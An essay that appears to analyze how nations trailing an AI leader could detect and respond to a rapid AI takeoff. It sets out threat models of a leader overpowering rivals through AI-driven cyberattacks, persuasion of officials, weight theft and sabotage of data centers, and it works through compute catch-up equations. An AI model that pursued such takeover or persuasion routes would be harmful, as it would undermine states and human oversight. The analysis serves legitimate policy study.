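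Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Followers therefore received the warning without the methods, which is a reasonable compromise from a safety standpoint. But a finance minister deciding whether to spend billions on chips would want to see the evidence, and might take longer to decide without it.

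This disclosure is largely voluntary. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for leading companies to publish information about how far they have automated their research. Even willing companies may run out of good measurements. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have to give up measuring task lengths by 2027, because long tasks are expensive to build and to test on people. Outsiders might then be unable to tell steady progress from a takeoff.

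Leaks could alert followers to a takeoff sooner. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the American government to support efforts to control the pace of automated AI development. With that many worried insiders, a company would struggle to keep a takeoff secret for long. But it could limit what it told most of its staff, and a foreign government might not act on an employee's word alone.

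Spies could give followers proof of a takeoff as well as a warning. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Few other followers have comparable intelligence services, so China would probably learn of a takeoff before most of America's allies did.

Followers may know about a takeoff well before they decide to respond to it. Soviet spies reported on the atomic bomb years before Hiroshima, but Stalin made the Soviet project a top priority only after the United States had used the weapon. A takeoff might not produce an event that dramatic until it was nearly over.

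Followers could also watch for signs that the leader is moving compute from customers to research. To do this, the leader would have to raise prices or limit use, and its customers would notice at once. The sign is ambiguous, though, because a leader might also limit use when demand outgrows its supply, as Anthropic did in early 2026.

### Whether the leader also has to mobilize

A leader that finished a takeoff would have very capable software, but it would still need factories, robots and weapons to overpower other countries by force. These take time to build, as the wartime bomber plants and the Mesquite shell factory showed, and followers could use that time to mobilize.

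AI would speed up the building of robots and factories. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimated that, with today's physical technology and AI doing all the mental work, robots and factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. Growing tenfold at that rate would take more than three years. Lifland agrees that hardware has longer lead times than software but thinks a year might be enough to make a substantial difference. A leader could also start with existing factories and tell their workers what to make, as the United States did in 1942.

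But a leader may not need force. It could use the chips it already has to run AI that breaks into its rivals' computers or persuades their officials and voters. The leader's lack of factories would then give followers no extra time.

Past cyberattacks have achieved less than this argument requires. Stuxnet, an American and Israeli computer worm, took years to prepare and destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. A much more capable AI could attack thousands of targets at once, but it would have trouble reaching systems with no outside connections, which probably include the most important parts of nuclear command.

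The evidence on persuasion is also mixed. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Conversations with the models changed people's political opinions, and special training made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive. But changing a survey answer is very different from making a government surrender. A leader in AI might do better by persuading a few officials at home, because an order from Washington could redirect most of the world's AI chips.

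Both methods would work best against the least prepared followers. Disconnecting critical systems and keeping backups takes less time than building a data center, so this kind of mobilization could still help in a short takeoff.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Followers could also try to slow the leader, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argue that any state trying to dominate AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and they call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

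A rival would begin with spying and could then secretly corrupt the leader's training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centers or their power plants, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat to deter a leader from starting a takeoff.

The idea suits a follower with little compute, since wrecking a data center takes much less than matching it. Sabotage could also buy time for ordinary mobilization. A delay of S months would extend the deadline for deciding (D) and mobilizing (M) beyond the takeoff time (T):

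D + M < T + S

For example, a follower that takes 6 months to decide and 14 to mobilize would be two months late for an 18-month takeoff. Sabotage that delayed the leader by three months would give the follower one month to spare.

Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster, objected in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because AI progress has no clear equivalent of a missile launch. METR, for example, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and would still not have been surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. A rival with less access would have to decide whether such uncertain evidence justified an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that a vague threat also deters, because a leader cannot be sure how far it can safely go.

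The leader could also prepare for sabotage by copying its weights to several sites and keeping its most important work off the internet. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage because China has already cut its main site's outside connections. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that states could count on finding and disabling a rival's project. They also worried about escalation. A follower that bombed data centers in Texas would be attacking a nuclear power and might not survive the response.

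Secret sabotage is less likely than an open attack to start a war, but it is a poor deterrent, because a leader that blames a failed training run on its own software will try again. Open attacks could deprive followers of their best source of warning. Iran has not let inspectors into its new enrichment plant since the bombing of June 2025, and an AI company under attack would have similar reasons to deny access to outside evaluators.

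## A model of a follower six months behind the leader

Comparing mobilization time with takeoff time shows whether a follower's new capacity would arrive before takeoff ends, but not how much it would help. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model in November 2026 that helps answer the second question. Gan built it to study agreements between two countries to pause AI, which depend on how quickly a follower that cheated could catch up.

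### The leader's equation

The model measures the leader's capability, F, on a scale from 0, the automated coder, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month the leader's capability grows by

growth of F = 0.0175 × 10^F × √(x × K)

K is the leader's compute, which starts at 1 and doubles every six months. The leader spends a share x of it on improving its models, with x equal to one half at full speed. Most of the rest serves customers. The square root represents diminishing returns, since quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. The term 10^F represents the help AI gives to research, so the same research effort achieves ten times as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The constant 0.0175 makes the takeoff last 18 months.

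The leader at first gains about 0.012 a month on the scale. Over 18 months, its compute grows eightfold, which makes research 2.8 times as fast, and better AI speeds research up another tenfold. By the end, the leader is gaining about 0.35 a month. It takes 15 months to get halfway up the scale and only three more to reach the top.

### The follower's equation

The follower's capability, F_B, grows in two ways:

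growth of F_B = 0.0016 × 2^(t/12) × 10^(F_B) + 0.106 × (F − F_B)

The first part is the follower's own research. Here t is the number of months since the takeoff began. The follower's compute also doubles every six months, and its research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so that capacity doubles every year. The second part is diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and stops if the follower catches up.

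None of these numbers is an estimate of a real country. Gan took three of them from the AI Futures Project: the 18-month takeoff, the six-month lag, and the 12-month catch-up time if the leader halts. The group had used the 18-month takeoff as an example. It had guessed that the United States led China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Gan assumed the doubling time for compute, the square root and the tenfold gain in productivity, then chose the follower's two constants to fit the lag and the catch-up time.

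### A constant lag and a widening gap

Suppose first that the follower simply repeats the leader's path six months later. At full speed, the leader's equation has an exact solution:

F = −log₁₀(1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1))

When the leader reaches 1 in month 18, the follower is where the leader was in month 12:

−log₁₀(1 − 0.492 × (2 − 1)) ≈ 0.29

| Month | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
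| 6 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The lag is always six months, but the gap in capability grows from 0.06 to 0.71. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a blog post from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, describes a similar effect for countries that adopt AI late and compares it to a cycling race. When the leading rider reaches a downhill stretch, a gap of 30 seconds becomes a longer distance on the road. The post's technical note derives both the accelerating growth and the fixed lag from the falling cost of automation.

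Very short lags matter too. A follower one month behind would be at 0.75 when the leader finished, and a follower three months behind would be at 0.49. The leader's closest domestic rivals could therefore be far behind in the last weeks, even if their models had seemed almost equal a year earlier.

At a score of 0.29, AI makes the follower's research about twice as productive as it was at 0, while the leader's is ten times as productive. The leader would therefore get roughly five times as much progress from the same research effort. The scale is arbitrary, so a score of 0.29 does not mean that the follower's AI is 29 percent as good as the leader's.

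This calculation leaves out diffusion. Under the follower's full equation, which includes it, the follower reaches about 0.36 in month 18. Its lag has shrunk to about five months, but the capability gap is still more than ten times as wide as at the start.

### Catching a leader that stops

If the leader halts at the beginning of the takeoff, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The 12-month figure is an input to the model, so it is not independent evidence that China would need a year.

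A follower that kept up by its own research would cover a six-month lag in six months, because its research would not slow down when the leader stopped. The follower in the model takes 12 months, so most of its early progress must come from diffusion, which fades as the gap closes. Gan calculates that diffusion supplies 81 percent of that progress, but the figure depends heavily on the assumed lag. In a simpler version of the model with constant research speeds, diffusion supplies 94 percent if the lag is four months and 58 percent if it is eight.

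The follower's own research is equal to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its compute. This makes the follower more like Moonshot than like China as a whole, whose combined chips roughly matched OpenAI's at the end of 2025.

Without diffusion, a follower needs half the leader's current compute to stay six months behind. It needs as much compute as the leader had six months ago, and the leader's compute has doubled since then.

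If the follower had as much compute as the leader but none of the leader's ideas diffused to it, it would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months. Equal compute therefore more than makes up for the lost ideas, with a net saving of more than seven months.

A follower that overtakes the leader can still lose. In one of Gan's examples, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it. The leader then resumes with all the chips it added during the pause and reaches 1 first, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace.

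### The value of mobilizing against a leader that keeps going

A leader in a takeoff may have no intention of halting. The same equations show what extra compute would then be worth. Suppose that the follower starts six months behind, gets no ideas from the leader, and has c times the leader's compute throughout. Its capability is

F_B = −log₁₀(1 − 0.492 × (√c × (2^(t/12) − 1) − 0.293))

where 0.293 represents the research the follower has to do to make up its initial lag.

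| Follower's compute, relative to the leader's | Time to catch a halted leader | Follower's capability when a leader at full speed reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11.3 months | 0.07 |
| 25 percent | 8.0 months | 0.16 |
| 50 percent | 6.0 months | 0.29 |
| 100 percent | 4.4 months | 0.61 |
| 200 percent | 3.3 months | Reaches 1 first, in month 16 |

Doubling the follower's compute saves a month or two if the leader has halted. If the leader continues at full speed, a follower with as much compute as the leader reaches more than twice the final capability of a follower with half as much, and finishes less than two months after the leader.

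The table assumes that the follower has the compute from the first day. Now suppose that it starts with half the leader's compute and draws level later. Its capability when the leader reaches 1 depends on when the new chips start working:

- At the start: 0.61
- In month 7: 0.50
- In month 15: 0.35
- Never: 0.29

A follower that takes three months to notice the takeoff and decide to act, then four months to take over an existing data center, gets its chips in month 7. It keeps about two-thirds of the benefit of having had them all along. If it gets them in month 15, most of the benefit is gone, even though three months of the takeoff remain. A typical new American data center would open in month 27, after the takeoff has ended.

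A leader could also slow down without stopping. Against Gan's weak follower, it could cut research to about 0.85 percent of its compute and still finish first, after 47 months. If it cut research to 0.5 percent and spent 25 percent on safety, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. But if the follower had half the leader's compute, then by the same rule the leader would have to keep about 25 percent of its own compute on research to be sure of staying ahead.

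That could be bad for safety, because a leader with strong rivals has less time to test its models. Mobilization also makes a pause harder to agree on. During a pause, both countries keep adding chips they do not use for research, and this latent power shortens the time a cheater would need. In the model, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year of pausing and 5.7 after two years, while the capability gap stays the same.

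Shorter catch-up times require more monitoring. In Gan's main example, after month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. For a follower with the leader's compute and no diffusion, the catch-up time would already be 4.4 months on the first day, so no agreement would be possible unless monitoring became cheaper. Halving its cost would be enough at the start. The dates depend on invented values for what each country gains and pays, but the problem would remain with other values because unused chips would keep accumulating.

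### A takeoff of 36 months

Gan also ran the model with a takeoff twice as long, keeping the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time. The follower that repeats the leader's path then stands at about 0.40 when the leader reaches 1, compared with 0.29 in the shorter takeoff:

−log₁₀(1 − 0.129 × (2^(30/12) − 1)) ≈ 0.40

New construction also becomes useful. If a follower with half the leader's compute opened enough data centers in month 27 to match the leader's compute, it would finish at about 0.55. It would have reached 0.86 with chips that started running on the first day.

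The longer takeoff hardly changes how long an agreement could last. The follower's catch-up time after two years of pausing is 5.8 months, and the agreement holds until month 19.1. But pausing removes less of the risk of a catastrophe such as losing control of AI. In Gan's scenario, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 26 percent chance of catastrophe in the slow case and 7 percent in the fast one. If the countries race instead, the chances are 87 and 80 percent, respectively. These probabilities follow from pessimistic assumptions about the risk of an unrestrained takeoff, which Gan also took from the AI Futures Project.

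### How far the assumptions hold

Diffusion might not continue through a takeoff, because a leader could stop selling access to its best models, publish less and improve its security. In the model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. With no diffusion, the follower would have only its own weak research and would take about 20 months to catch up.

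An article in Lawfare argues that knowledge is very hard to contain, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its competitors too. Its example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. But Google chose to publish the design, which a leader in a takeoff probably would not do.

The equation may also overstate the follower's progress in the last months, when the gap is widest and diffusion is therefore fastest, because a follower with few chips might learn of a new training method but be unable to use it. But a follower that stole the leader's weights would close the whole gap at once, which a steady monthly rate cannot represent. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, and that a slower leader with better security could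 end up with a larger lead.

Compute grows less smoothly in practice than in the model. Anthropic increased its compute capacity by almost a quarter within weeks when it rented Colossus 1. Under the square-root rule, increasing research compute by a quarter would speed up research by about 12 percent.

The model also assumes that both sides quadruple their compute every year, which China cannot do at present because Huawei does not make enough chips. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to the time needed to catch a halted leader. Slower growth has a larger effect if the leader keeps going. A follower that began with the leader's compute but only doubled it each year would finish at 0.33 instead of 0.61.

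Finally, the model has only one follower, and the leader does not respond to it. Several followers could pool their chips, and two equal ones would together do research about 41 percent faster than either alone. But more rivals could make everyone race harder. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models several laboratories that share the risk of a catastrophe. When a rule makes every laboratory spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the laboratories raise their research share from 50 percent to 75 percent, which cancels part of the rule's benefit. A leader that reacted to a follower's mobilization in the same way would be harder to catch than the calculations here suggest.

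### Other models of racing and catching up

In Gan's takeoff model, the follower always runs at full speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms choose their speeds. Both have the same top speed and neither learns from the other, so a follower can catch up only if the leader slows down. The leader may do so out of self-interest, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is high enough, there is a stable outcome in which the leader advances a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. If the risk is low, both firms race.

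Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time, because each can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh also point to older models of patent races, in which followers may leap ahead or become discouraged. A discouraged follower might not mobilize at all, which Gan's equations do not include.

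*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each decide whether to race or pause. The capability gap is essential to the model because the leading state can more easily pause, while the trailing state is tempted to cut corners on safety. Rapid mobilization could therefore both strengthen the check on a leader and increase the risk of an accident.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models separate gaps in technology, hardware and integration between a leader and a follower. In the model, better AI encourages wider use, which generates experience that improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The gaps tended to close in about 20 percent of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 percent of those cases involved technology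 that improved itself.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. A lead in technology was self-reinforcing across more than 60 percent of the range for technology's effect on its own progress.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest response slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware. It prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving technology, but in only about 12 percent of the cases with it. The follower did not expand its own capacity faster in any of the responses, so the results are more informative about obstructing a leader than about mobilizing against one.

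A summary by the same author, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that with self-improving technology, the 100-fold gap took a median of about ten years to develop, but only three in some simulations. Without self-improving technology, the median was about 14.5 years.
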